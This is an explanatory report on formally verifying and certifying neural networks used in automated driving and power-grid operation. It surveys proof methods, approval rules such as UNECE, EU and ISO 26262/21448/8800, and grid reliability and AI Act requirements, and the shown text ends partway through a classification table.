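# Certifying safety-critical neural networks in automated driving and power grid operation

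## Neural networks in cars and grids, and what a formal guarantee is

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, which a computer sets by fitting the function to examples. It is safety-critical if a wrong output can injure people or cut off a service they depend on. Such networks are used in automated driving, where a wrong output can lead to a collision, and in the operation of electricity grids, where it can contribute to an overload that spreads from line to line until a region loses power. Before such a system goes into use, somebody usually has to confirm that it meets stated safety requirements. This is hard for neural networks because their behaviour comes from training, and engineers cannot tell by looking at the parameters what a network will do with an input they have never tried.

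Formal verification, a branch of computer science, is one response to this difficulty. It uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a precisely stated requirement in every case the requirement covers. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) describes how researchers extended the method to neural networks from earlier uses in hardware, security protocols and distributed computing.

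### Networks in the car

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. It must detect what is around the car, predict what other road users will do, and plan and control the car's motion. At the robotaxi company Waymo, neural networks now do most of this work. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), one network merges data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a description of the objects around the car. A second network, trained with Google's Gemini model, handles rare situations that call for general knowledge. In Waymo's example, a vehicle is burning ahead, and the car should take another route or turn round even if the lane beside the fire is free. A third component uses the results of both networks to predict the behaviour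 of other road users and generate trajectories for the car.

Waymo first trains models that are too large to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to reproduce their behaviour and installs those. A proof about the larger model does not carry over to the student, so any proof about the car would have to be about the student.

These networks are in service in cars without a human driver. Waymo reports more than 200 million fully autonomous miles (*10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) puts the fleet at roughly 4,000 cars, citing a Semafor report. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to data from the state's regulator cited in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026).

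Companies disagree about how much of the driving task to give to a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports that Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are developing "end-to-end" networks, which take in raw sensor data and put out steering commands. According to Teslarati, Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, has described a training process that adjusts the whole chain at once, from the controls back to the sensor inputs. The approaches differ less than the companies suggest. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* notes that Waymo's design also relies on a large pre-trained vision-language model, and Waymo itself trains its components jointly. However, Waymo keeps explicit intermediate results, such as objects and the layout of the road. These matter for proof because a requirement to stay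 two metres away from a cyclist needs a variable for the cyclist's position, and a network that goes straight from pixels to steering may not contain one.

Waymo also runs a separate validation layer in the car that checks every proposed trajectory against physical constraints and traffic law and blocks those that risk a collision. This layer is a runtime monitor, a component that checks the system during operation and can trigger a fallback. Engineers usually keep monitors simple so that they can analyse them separately from the rest of the system. But Waymo describes its layer as "AI-based", and neither of the company's two posts specifies the constraints or includes a proof that the layer enforces them.

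### Networks in the grid

A grid operator has to match generation to demand from moment to moment and keep the flow on each line within its limit. Researchers have proposed neural networks for nearly every part of this job, but control rooms use far fewer than have been proposed. One strand of the research is *graph machine learning*, in which the neural network takes the grid's layout of nodes and lines as part of its input. The survey *Graph Machine Learning* (2026) counts 792 publications on this strand alone, 356 of them from 2025.

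Forecasting is the use with the clearest record of service. The National Energy System Operator (NESO), which runs Great Britain's electricity system, uses Quartz Solar to predict solar generation and decide how much reserve capacity to buy, as pv magazine's *AI powered solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025) reported. The tool forecasts up to 36 hours ahead and updates every minute, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. For the first six hours it relies on a deep-learning model, PVNet, which NESO's *PV Nowcasting* lists as operational. By the own figures of its non-profit developer, Open Climate Fix, the tool halved forecasting errors and saves £30 million a year.

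Machine learning in a control room does not always involve neural networks. According to ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), the Texas grid operator forecasts the charge of the batteries on its grid and the consumption of large flexible loads by averaging seven models, most of them built from decision trees. One neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather conditions.

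Networks can also classify operating states as secure or insecure. Roughly, a state is secure if the grid would stay within its limits after a fault, such as the sudden loss of a line. Simulating every fault takes time, so researchers simulate many cases in advance and train a classifier on the results. *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025) does this with linear support vector machines, which are simpler than neural networks. For each critical fault, the program looks for a flat boundary that separates most of the secure states from most of the insecure ones. A neural network can learn a curved boundary that fits the data better. With either method, some insecure states can fall on the secure side of the boundary, where they look safe to the operator. The 2025 study used a test grid. A December 2024 brochure from CIGRE, an international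 association of power engineers, included security assessment among five use cases, but it described them as applications that operators use or can use, so it is not evidence of routine service.

Optimal power flow (OPF) is the problem of finding the lowest-cost generator outputs that keep the grid within its limits. A trained neural network can approximate the solution much faster than a conventional solver. ERCOT's present calculation is slow enough to restrict the studies it can run in real time, but ERCOT lists the neural network approach only among potential applications. Using neural networks to control the grid is even further from deployment. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (2026) surveys work on neural networks that learn by trial and error to regulate voltage and frequency, and treats it as a research field. NESO plans to use machine learning in dispatch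 decisions, according to its *Volta programme*. Verdantix's *AI In Grid Operations*, a consultancy's market note and so a weak source, finds that adoption is growing in forecasting but limited in real-time autonomous control.

In a driverless car, a neural network's output can reach the brakes and steering with no human in between. The neural networks known to be in service on power grids supply a number, and an operator or a conventional program determines how it is used. A bad solar forecast can still leave the grid short of reserve, but there is usually time to correct it. Proofs about OPF and control networks therefore mostly concern systems that operators might install, while proofs about driving networks concern a kind of system that already carries passengers.

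### Verification, validation, certification and the safety case

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a system meets its specification, from validation, which establishes that the specification is the right one. For example, a car verified to meet a specification that forbids exceeding the posted speed limit may still drive too fast for an icy bend, because the specification left out ice.

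In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) observe that part of a trained network's specification is implicit in its training data. They conclude that developers must validate the data as well, for example by making sure that the examples from which a network learns manoeuvres contain no risky driving.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A mathematical proof can be part of that evidence, along with road tests, simulations and records of how the developer works. The argument has to connect the proved property to the safety of the whole system, because a correct proof of an irrelevant property is not evidence of safety.

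Certification is the formal confirmation by an authority or another recognised body that something meets a set of requirements. Product approval covers a vehicle or a piece of software, but a certificate can also cover a person, such as a control-room operator who has passed an examination, or an organisation whose safety management an auditor has inspected. Rules often combine several of these. According to The Korea Herald, the UN regulations for automated driving that governments adopted in June 2026 require both evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk and audited safety processes at the manufacturer. An audit can show that a company works carefully, but not how a particular network responds to a particular input. Formal verification examines the network itself, in one version with one set of parameters.

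In machine learning, "certification" can mean a mathematical guarantee about a network's decisions, as it does in Kwiatkowska and Zhang's work. No authority takes part, so a network "certified" in this sense may have no approval for use anywhere.

### The ReLU network

Much of the work on proof deals with ReLU networks. Each unit in such a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, and passes the result on if it is positive; otherwise it puts out zero. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit".) Once it is known which units are positive and which are zero, only sums and multiplications by constants remain. The inputs therefore fall into regions, and within each region the whole network is a linear function plus a constant:

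f(x) = Aₖx + cₖ for every input x in region k

Here Aₖ is a table of fixed coefficients and cₖ is a list of constants, both specific to the region. The number of regions is finite but can grow exponentially with the number of units.

A small network that Kwiatkowska and Zhang use for illustration has two inputs, x₁ and x₂. Its first output works out as

y₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) + 3 · max(0, x₁ − x₂)

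If both inputs lie between −1 and 1, four regions cover all the possibilities:

| Region | Formula for y₁ | Largest value of y₁ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 4x₁ − 2x₂ | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0 | 3x₁ − 3x₂ | 6 |
| x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≤ 0 | 0 | 0 |

### Test, estimate and proof

One possible claim is that y₁ never exceeds 5 for these inputs. A test checks this for a single case. When x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, y₁ is 4, so the test passes, but this shows only that the claim holds at that point.

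A statistical estimate is made by testing many randomly drawn cases, and it gives a failure rate with a confidence level. If a hundred random inputs all pass, a statistician can state with 95% confidence that the claim fails for less than about 3% of inputs drawn in the same way. This is correct, since the true share is about 1.7%, but the claim is still false because the output is 6 at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1. A hundred random tests would miss every such failure about one time in six. The estimate also holds only for the distribution from which the inputs came, and traffic in a new city may follow a different one.

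A proof covers every case in a stated set. The table proves that y₁ never exceeds 6, because the four regions together contain all the permitted inputs and none allows a larger value. The proof holds regardless of how often each input occurs, but it gives no information about inputs outside the stated set.

Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe the general problem as checking whether the output satisfies a postcondition for every input that satisfies a precondition. A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, may confirm the property, return a counterexample, or stop without an answer.

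In an early experiment, Cheng and colleagues examined several versions of a neural network that predicts motion for motorway driving, with 84 input variables describing the car, its nearest neighbours and the road. They wanted to show that the network never suggests a high sideways speed to the left when another vehicle is on that side. Their method translated the network into a set of constraints and searched for the highest speed those constraints allow. The speed here is the mean of the distribution that the network outputs. For the smallest version, with 4 × 10 units, the method found a maximum of 0.69 metres per second in 5.4 seconds. For the largest, with 4 × 60 units, the program ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it did prove, in about three hours, that the speed can never exceed 3 metres per second.

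That last result is proven but gives only weak assurance, because at 3 metres per second a car crosses a typical lane in little more than a second. Versions of the network trained on the same data also differed widely, with maxima between 0.47 and 2.11 metres per second where the program found one, so each version needs its own proof. The property is also open-loop, meaning that it covers the network's outputs but not the car's response to them. Whether a collision can follow depends on how the network and the car interact over time.

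### States that a system can and cannot reach

A bathtub is enough to introduce the terms. The state of a system is the information needed to work out what can happen next. For the tub, the height of the water is sufficient. Suppose the tub starts empty, its rim is at 50 centimetres, the tap delivers at most 10 litres a minute, and the overflow drain can remove 12 litres a minute once the water reaches 42 centimetres.

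The reachable set contains all states that the system can get into from its starting states under the stated assumptions. Here it contains no water level above 42 centimetres, however anyone turns the tap. The unsafe set contains the states that must never occur, which here are all levels above the rim. The two sets have no state in common, so a flooded bathroom is an unreachable scenario, meaning that no behaviour the assumptions permit can produce it. One can know this without trying every way of turning the tap.

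The conclusion is guaranteed only if the assumptions hold. If a flannel blocks the overflow, or somebody climbs into the full tub, water can run over the rim even though the proof is correct. In driving, the state includes the positions and speeds of the car and the road users around it, the unsafe set contains the collisions, and the assumptions must limit, for example, how hard the car in front can brake. For a grid, the state includes voltages and power flows, the unsafe set includes overloads that last too long, and the assumptions limit how many elements can fail at once.

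## What approval rules for automated driving require

The World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), part of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), writes vehicle rules that many countries share. On 24 June 2026 it adopted its first rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. The rules come in two texts because the forum works under two treaties. The UN Regulation falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes countries without government vehicle approval, such as the United States.

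Both texts apply to automated driving systems (ADS) at Level 3 and above on the scale of the engineering association SAE International, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A Level 3 system lets the driver look away from the road in certain situations, such as on a motorway, but the driver must take over when the system signals. Neither text covers simpler assistance such as adaptive cruise control.

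### What a manufacturer submits

The manufacturer must show that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* lists the main requirements. The manufacturer needs an audited safety management system and credible test environments. It must present results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, and keep monitoring its vehicles and reporting on them once they are in service.

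A safety management system is a company's set of procedures for looking for hazards, deciding who may accept a risk, and responding to incidents throughout the product's life. Auditors might find, for example, that no one has to review a retrained network before engineers install it.

A test environment is credible if its results predict what happens on the road. A manufacturer that simulates emergency braking would compare the simulated stopping distances with track measurements, including on wet surfaces if the simulation covers rain. For a neural network that processes camera images, realistic images matter as much as realistic braking. If the simulated images lack the glare and noise that cause the network to miss a pedestrian in real ones, a good result in simulation is weak evidence of how it will perform on the road.

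The safety case brings all this together. One claim might be that the car avoids pedestrians who step out from between parked cars at speeds up to 50 kilometres per hour. The manufacturer would have to support that claim with evidence from simulations and track tests, and with an argument for why the tested pedestrians, distances and lighting represent those the car will meet.

After approval, the manufacturer collects data on how the system performs and reports certain events to the authorities. The vehicles must carry a system that stores safety-relevant data. Monitoring can reveal a wrong assumption in the safety case, for instance if pedestrians in a new city cross between parked cars far more often than the manufacturer assumed.

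In March 2026 the representative of Japan, who co-chaired the drafting group, told WP.29 that the texts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The statement is in the session reports that accompany UNECE's *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A commentary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), similarly notes that the Global Technical Regulation sets no single performance threshold.

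A fixed test is easy to judge, but a manufacturer can tune its system to pass it, and a short list of tests leaves out most of what happens in traffic. A safety case can address rare and complicated situations, but its quality depends on the manufacturer's choice of claims and on whether the authority's assessors understand neural networks well enough to notice a gap in the argument.

### The competent and careful human driver

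A competent and careful driver is a more demanding standard than the average driver, because accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. But the manufacturer has to work out how a competent and careful driver performs, because no table lists this.

UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the guidance on the two texts, treats the phrase as a general concept and a technology-neutral comparator. Manufacturers should explain how they determine and apply it, and take national differences into account. They may use a reference driver, a description of careful behaviour, or both, and the authority should not presume that one approach is better than another. A manufacturer that uses data on a population of drivers has to select and process them appropriately.

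The choice of reference driver can decide whether a collision counts against the ADS. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the road 45 metres ahead of a car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 kilometres per hour). A reference driver who reacts after 0.75 seconds and brakes at 8 metres per second squared travels 15 metres before braking and 25 while braking, so the car stops after 40 metres. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the total is 55 metres and the car hits the pedestrian. A manufacturer must build an ADS that avoids this collision if it uses the faster driver as its benchmark, but can argue that no human would have avoided it if it uses the slower one.

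An authority can reject a poor justification, but two manufacturers may still win approval under different criteria. Anyone turning the phrase into a formal specification has to pick numbers that it does not supply.

### Number, date and guidance

The UN Regulation can enter into force at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, and no manufacturer can hold an approval under it until then. The United Nations (2026) sent the text to the members of the 1958 agreement on 30 July 2026, and they have six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them object, the regulation will count as adopted under the treaty and enter into force on the same day. UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the June vote, which is wrong for the UN Regulation.

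The UN Regulation on automated driving is almost certainly No. 185. According to UNECE's *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the final June version replaced several placeholders with "[185]", and the notice of 30 July still has the brackets. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, lists a request for further work that refers to UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 without brackets.

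The regulation could be in force for some weeks before the guidance on it is final. UNECE's *ADS* (2026), the May 2026 draft of the guidance, is meant to explain the requirements and help authorities apply them in the same way, and it adds no new obligations. It covers matters that may well determine whether a system is approved, such as the structure of a safety case, the credibility of simulations and the threshold at which an event becomes a critical occurrence. The working party responsible for automated vehicles reviewed a revised version in September 2026, according to the session report with UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). WP.29 is due to consider the guidance in November and may adopt it in March 2027.

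Governments are also still discussing some definitions. In May 2026 an expert from the organisation Sentient Futures proposed including animals among the "other road users" whom an ADS must take into account. The experts noted that the draft already lists animal behaviours in as much detail as those of pedestrians and cyclists, but some asked whether the change would oblige a car to respond to insects. The experts postponed the decision. The definition they choose would determine what a proof that a car never hits another road user covers. According to the request listed by GlobalAutoRegs, at least two more rounds of amendments are expected, with final drafts no later than January 2029.

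### The European Union's regulation

The European Union has had its own approval rules for driverless vehicles since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, vehicles that run a fixed route between two points, and automated valet parking.

It defines unreasonable risk as an overall risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle. The comparison must be with comparable transport services and situations within the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the ADS is designed to work. The manufacturer sets these conditions, which include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, road markings and the type of road. The ADS must recognise when it reaches their limits.

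The word "overall" is open to interpretation. Suppose that, over some amount of driving, human drivers cause eight serious crashes on ordinary streets and two at roadworks. An ADS that causes four on ordinary streets and five at roadworks over the same amount of driving has a lower total, nine instead of ten, but is more than twice as dangerous at roadworks. Whether its risk is unreasonable depends on whether roadworks count as a separate situation. A proof that one kind of collision cannot happen also does not establish that the risk is acceptable, because the comparison includes every other kind.

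The manufacturer must define acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, taking into account any available accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven vehicles, and the state of the art. A footnote gives one fatality per ten million hours of operation as an indicative figure.

The technical requirements follow a division of traffic into nominal, critical and failure scenarios:

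| Scenario | What it covers | Example | What the ADS must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Reasonably foreseeable, non-critical interactions with other traffic within the ODD | Following a lorry in light rain | Drive at a safe speed, keep appropriate distances, obey traffic rules and anticipate what others may do |
| Critical | Edge cases and operational insufficiencies, including weather, human factors and miscommunication | Low sun that dazzles a camera | Detect the risk of a collision, then brake or steer to avoid reasonably foreseeable collisions |
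| Failure | Breakdown of a component of the ADS or the vehicle | A broken steering motor | Diagnose the failure and, if it can no longer perform the whole driving task, bring the vehicle to a safe stop |

Few of the performance requirements contain numbers. If a vehicle carries standing passengers and no specific traffic rule applies, its combined horizontal acceleration must normally stay below 2.4 metres per second squared, and the rate at which the acceleration changes must stay below 5 metres per second cubed. In a safe stop, the ADS should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared, except after a severe failure. An engineer can translate these limits almost directly into a formal specification. The phrase "appropriate distances" is harder to translate because someone must first decide how many metres are appropriate at each speed and on each surface. An annex on traffic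 scenarios gives some of the missing values, including a formula for vehicles that cut in.

The application form requires specifications for normal and emergency operation, acceptance criteria, and a description of how the manufacturer verified and validated the system. The manufacturer must explain how it selected the scenarios, assess the credibility of its tools, and report the uncertainty of its results. It also signs a declaration that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks.

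In March 2026 the European Commission amended these rules with *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, which mostly concerns valet parking and leaves the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged. Until then, the EU had allowed driverless vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations per vehicle type and year. The Commission wanted to lift this limit, starting with valet parking, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* extends the approval rules for vehicles produced in unlimited numbers to valet parking.

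The amendment requires cars using automated valet parking to drive no faster than 30 kilometres per hour and to avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in their path. This is stricter than the rule for other driverless vehicles, which must avoid only reasonably foreseeable collisions. Formal verification deals with claims about all cases, but the approval procedure relies on tests. The amendment lists basic scenarios, such as an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and the approval authority sets the criteria for passing them.

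Several of these tests use the "smallest relevant object" as the obstacle. The amendment defines this as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies its size. A system with poor detection could therefore be tested with an easier obstacle unless the authority objects. A proof that used the same definition would have the same weakness.

### The United States and China

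The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal vehicle safety standards in the United States but does not approve vehicle models before sale. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against the standards, and the agency can investigate and order recalls afterwards. In January 2026, it asked for public comments on the draft Global Technical Regulation, including on possible conflicts with existing federal standards.

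The June vote alone does not oblige American manufacturers to write a safety case. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement is expected to start a national process for adopting all or part of the text. A country that concludes it cannot do so tells WP.29 why in writing. NHTSA is also doing its own research and rulemaking, and it now reports on this work to Congress twice a year. The third and most recent of these reports is NHTSA's *Report to Congress*.

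China has gone further towards a national rule. Its representative told the working party in January 2026 about a national regulation that follows the draft Global Technical Regulation and adds more detailed provisions, according to UNECE's session report. A manufacturer that prepares a single safety case for all markets may therefore have to supplement it for China.

### What the ISO standards ask for

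Approval rules set the goal, but much of the engineering practice behind a safety case comes from voluntary standards of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). These standards address different causes of danger.

ISO 26262 deals with faults in electrical and electronic systems, such as a broken sensor cable or a programming error. Engineers identify the hazards a fault could cause and rate each by its severity, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how well a driver could control it. In a driverless car nobody can take control, so this last rating is usually the worst. The ratings determine whether ordinary quality management is enough or the hazard needs an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. The engineers then derive requirements for the system and pass them down to individual pieces of hardware and software. Finally, they test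 the software against its requirements and measure how much of the code the tests executed.

This procedure suits trained networks poorly. Nobody can write a complete requirement for what a pedestrian looks like, and no line of code corresponds to pedestrians, so engineers cannot trace the requirement to the code. Measuring code coverage does not help either, because a ReLU network performs much the same multiplications and additions for every input. A handful of images can execute all of its code without showing whether the network recognises a child in a costume. Most importantly, the network may miss the child with no fault present, because the computer can correctly calculate the output that the parameters determine and that output can still be wrong. ISO 26262 remains useful for the parts around the network, such as the memory that holds the parameters, where a single altered bit is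 a fault in the ordinary sense.

ISO 21448, known as SOTIF ("safety of the intended functionality"), covers hazards that arise when every component works as designed but the design is insufficient, as well as hazards from foreseeable misuse. The standard requires the manufacturer to look for such insufficiencies and the conditions that trigger them. For example, if low sun prevents a camera network from detecting a red traffic light, the network's limited performance is the insufficiency and the low sun is the triggering condition. The manufacturer can then add another sensor or exclude such light from the ODD.

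ISO 21448 also requires a search for dangerous scenarios that nobody has thought of, for instance through long test drives and varied simulations. The manufacturer has to argue that the risk from known and unknown scenarios is low enough, but does not have to show that no dangerous scenario remains.

The EU regulation makes the same distinction under slightly different names. "Functional safety" covers hazards from malfunctions, while "operational safety" covers hazards from insufficient functions, disturbances such as fog, and foreseeable human error.

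ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies both ideas to machine learning in road vehicles. A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish before it has a full international standard. Manufacturers that follow ISO/PAS 8800 have to derive safety requirements for the learned component from those of the vehicle, and treat data as part of the design. They specify what the training and test data must contain, check whether the data meet those requirements, and analyse how gaps could lead to unsafe outputs. For example, if a data set contains hardly any wheelchair users at night, a high average score on it is poor evidence that the network will detect them. The document also covers the choice of network, measures in the surrounding system that can catch the network's errors, monitoring during operation, and an argument that brings the evidence together.

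ISO/PAS 8800 fits neural networks much better than ISO 26262 does. But it leaves the manufacturer to decide which properties the network must have and how much evidence is enough, so two companies can follow it and reach very different levels of assurance.

### How the EU AI Act reaches vehicles

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on providers of high-risk AI systems, which can include AI used as a safety component of a product. However, most of the Act does not apply directly to vehicles that need type approval. Legislators instead amended the existing legislation on these vehicles.

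Under the amendments, the Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new vehicle rules about AI safety components. These requirements cover risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Regulation 2022/1426 is based on one of the amended laws, so the requirements can reach ADS manufacturers through future versions of it. "Take into account" gives the Commission some freedom, which it will need because human oversight cannot mean the same thing in a driverless taxi as in software that sorts job applications. The Commission's stated reasons for the March 2026 amendment do not mention the AI Act.

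### Whether any of these rules requires a proof

The EU regulation, the AI Act and the three ISO documents do not require a formal proof of how a neural network behaves, and the official summaries of the two UN texts do not list one among the manufacturer's duties. ISO 26262 lists formal verification as one method for checking software, but a manufacturer can comply by other means.

In a safety case for the UN rules, a manufacturer could still use a proof to support a specific claim, such as that the planned path never crosses the edge of the road under stated conditions. In an EU application, the proof would belong with the description of verification methods and results. The authority would have to examine the proof's assumptions as well as its mathematics. If the proof assumes a dry road but the ODD includes rain, the manufacturer needs other evidence for wet roads.

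## What rules apply to neural networks in grid operation

In Europe, a manufacturer needs approval for an automated driving system before it can sell the vehicle. No such approval exists for software that advises a grid operator or acts on the grid. Grid rules mostly bind the company that runs the grid and set out the condition it must keep the grid in, whatever software it uses.

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes North America's reliability standards, which become binding in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them. A transmission operator, the company that runs the high-voltage lines in an area, must assess the state of the grid, or have someone else do it, at least every 30 minutes. If the grid exceeds one of the limits that guard against cascading failures, the operator has at most 30 minutes to bring it back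 within that limit. In the EU, Commission Regulation 2017/1485 requires operators to simulate the loss of equipment and check whether the grid meets the N-1 criterion, which means it stays within its limits after losing any single major element.

These rules give operators considerable freedom to use neural networks. NERC's definition of a real-time assessment lists the required inputs, including demand, generator output and lines out of service, but does not prescribe a method of calculation. It also allows an outside company to supply the assessment. In principle, an operator could use a neural network for part of the work without getting the network approved.

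### Who answers for a decision in the control room

Suppose a neural network wrongly classifies the grid as secure. The person on shift therefore leaves the generators as they are, and the next line failure overloads two other lines for an hour. Under NERC's standards, the company acting as transmission operator is responsible for the breach, and in the United States the penalty can exceed one million dollars per violation per day. The person on shift must hold a NERC certificate, but the company pays the penalty. NERC does not normally supervise the neural network's supplier, so the transmission operator can only try to recover its losses under their contract.

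The blackout of August 2003, which cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, shows how this works with ordinary software. A programming fault stopped the control room alarms at FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, and for more than an hour its staff did not realise that they were losing lines. The joint US-Canadian task force that investigated the blackout described the software fault in detail, but it counted FirstEnergy's poor awareness of its own system among the causes, because the company had no adequate way to notice that its tools had failed. NERC's standards were voluntary at the time. Congress made them enforceable through the Energy Policy Act of 2005, according to POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards* (2026).

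ERCOT describes machine learning in the control room as decision support that gives operators real-time insights and recommendations so they can decide faster. On paper, this leaves responsibility unchanged. That description becomes harder to defend as the advice comes faster and operators have less time to check it. An operator with two minutes to act and no second source of information is hardly making an independent decision, though the company is just as liable.

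### NERC's white paper and other guidance

NERC's white paper on AI in real-time operations (Revision 1, November 2024) covers validation, human oversight and trust. Its recommendations are advisory, so ignoring them does not violate a reliability standard.

An invented example shows why the three subjects are hard to separate. Suppose a network screens 10,000 states of the grid, of which 100 are insecure. It recognises 95 of the insecure states and raises false alarms for 3% of the secure ones, or 297 states. About three in four alarms are then false, and operators may start to disregard them. A human can check each alarm with a conventional simulation and discard the false ones. But the five insecure states that the network missed produce no alarm, so nothing prompts a check. Human oversight therefore helps with false alarms but hardly at all with missed states, which have to be dealt with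 in validation, before the network goes into service.

The international association CIGRE set up a working group on machine learning in network operation in early 2022, and the group finished its brochure in mid-2024. The brochure is a guide to the technology's maturity, requirements and risks for professionals at system operators, who face too much data, unfamiliar operating conditions and a growing mental load. It has no legal force either, and a utility cannot obtain a certificate for following it.

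The nearest thing to a shared procedure is still under construction. T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities* describes SAFERai.power, a project of the research institute EPRI with more than 25 founding members, including NERC and the grid operators PJM and MISO. The members plan to produce three things:

- a framework that covers failure modes, levels of autonomy, guardrails and tiers of use
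- templates in which suppliers and utilities document the risks of a system
- an open-source toolkit for assessing whether an application is ready for operation

The templates could come to resemble a safety case, since they would combine evidence from the supplier and the user. But participation is voluntary, and a utility using the toolkit would be judging its own system. NERC's membership may matter more in the long run if the project gives NERC material for a future standard.

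### The new American standards concern AI as a consumer

NERC and FERC have been very active on AI in 2026, mostly because of the electricity it uses. FERC's *Order Directing the North American Electric Reliability Corporation to File Reliability Standard(s)* (2026) concerns "computational loads". NERC's proposed definition of the term, reproduced in a presentation by the grid operator PJM (2026), covers sites used for training and running AI, cryptocurrency mining and other data-centre work. NERC had to file one or more mandatory standards by 31 December 2026 and has until 1 March 2027 to submit a work plan for further standards. NERC and PJM sent FERC separate proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026).

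The concern is that data centres can change their demand almost instantly, which can destabilise the voltage. POWER Magazine cites a filing in which NERC's chief executive pointed to events in Virginia and Texas where large data centres responded to a disturbance and amplified it. FERC's order opens the way to making the owners of such sites directly accountable for reliability. It does not cover a neural network that helps operate the grid, even if the network runs in one of these data centres.

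The order still matters indirectly for proofs about grids, because any such proof has to assume limits on how far and how fast demand can change. Limits that suited a city of households may be wrong once a large data centre is built nearby. A binding standard for how these loads behave would give engineers a firmer basis for choosing those limits.

One existing standard, CIP-010, covers control-room software, but for cybersecurity reasons. It requires utilities to keep a record of the software on important systems, known as a baseline, and to authorise changes to it. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities*, a consultancy's blog post, warns that a supplier can update a model and change how a tool behaves without altering the baseline. This could happen if the model runs on the supplier's servers. The utility's records would then show no change, even though a proof about the old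 parameters would no longer apply.

### When the EU treats grid software as high-risk

The EU's AI Act comes closer to regulating the network itself. Its Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of the electricity supply. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026) explain how the Commission reads such terms. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The draft was open for public consultation until 23 July 2026, according to the Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*.

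*Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, lists three conditions that must all be met for a system to be high-risk. The provider must intend the system as a safety component, it must be used in running the infrastructure, and the organisation using it must be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another. A grid operator does not have to tell its supplier whether it has been designated. It can instead demand compliance in its procurement documents, so a supplier may build a system to the high-risk requirements without knowing whether the law requires it.

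The draft defines "safety component" narrowly, as a system that directly protects the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for example by detecting situations that may directly lead to physical harm, by limiting harm, or by supervising another safety system. The definition excludes software that only informs people or improves efficiency, and software used solely for cybersecurity.

The table applies this to electricity. The first three rows follow examples in the draft, and the classification of the last two is an inference from the draft's criteria.

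| Use of AI | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting demand or short-term imbalances | Not high-risk | No direct link between the forecast and harm |
| Warning the control room of a likely outage | Not high-risk | One precaution among several, and the operator decides what to do |
| Detecting anomalies to monitor load distribution, grid stability or shutdown procedures | High-risk | It monitors critical functions |
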